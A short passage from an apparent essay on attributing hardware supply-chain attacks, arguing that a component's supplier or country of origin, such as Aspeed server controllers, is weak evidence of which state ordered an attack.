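These records are less informative when everyone uses the same supplier. If nearly every server has a controller from the Taiwanese company Aspeed, finding one in every failed server means very little. Investigators would also have to consider every state that could have infiltrated Aspeed, as well as Taiwan's own government. Russian attackers used an American product in the SolarWinds attack, and Israel used pagers with a Taiwanese brand. A state that wanted to frame China could tamper with a Chinese part, so the country on the label is weak evidence of who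 ordered the attack.
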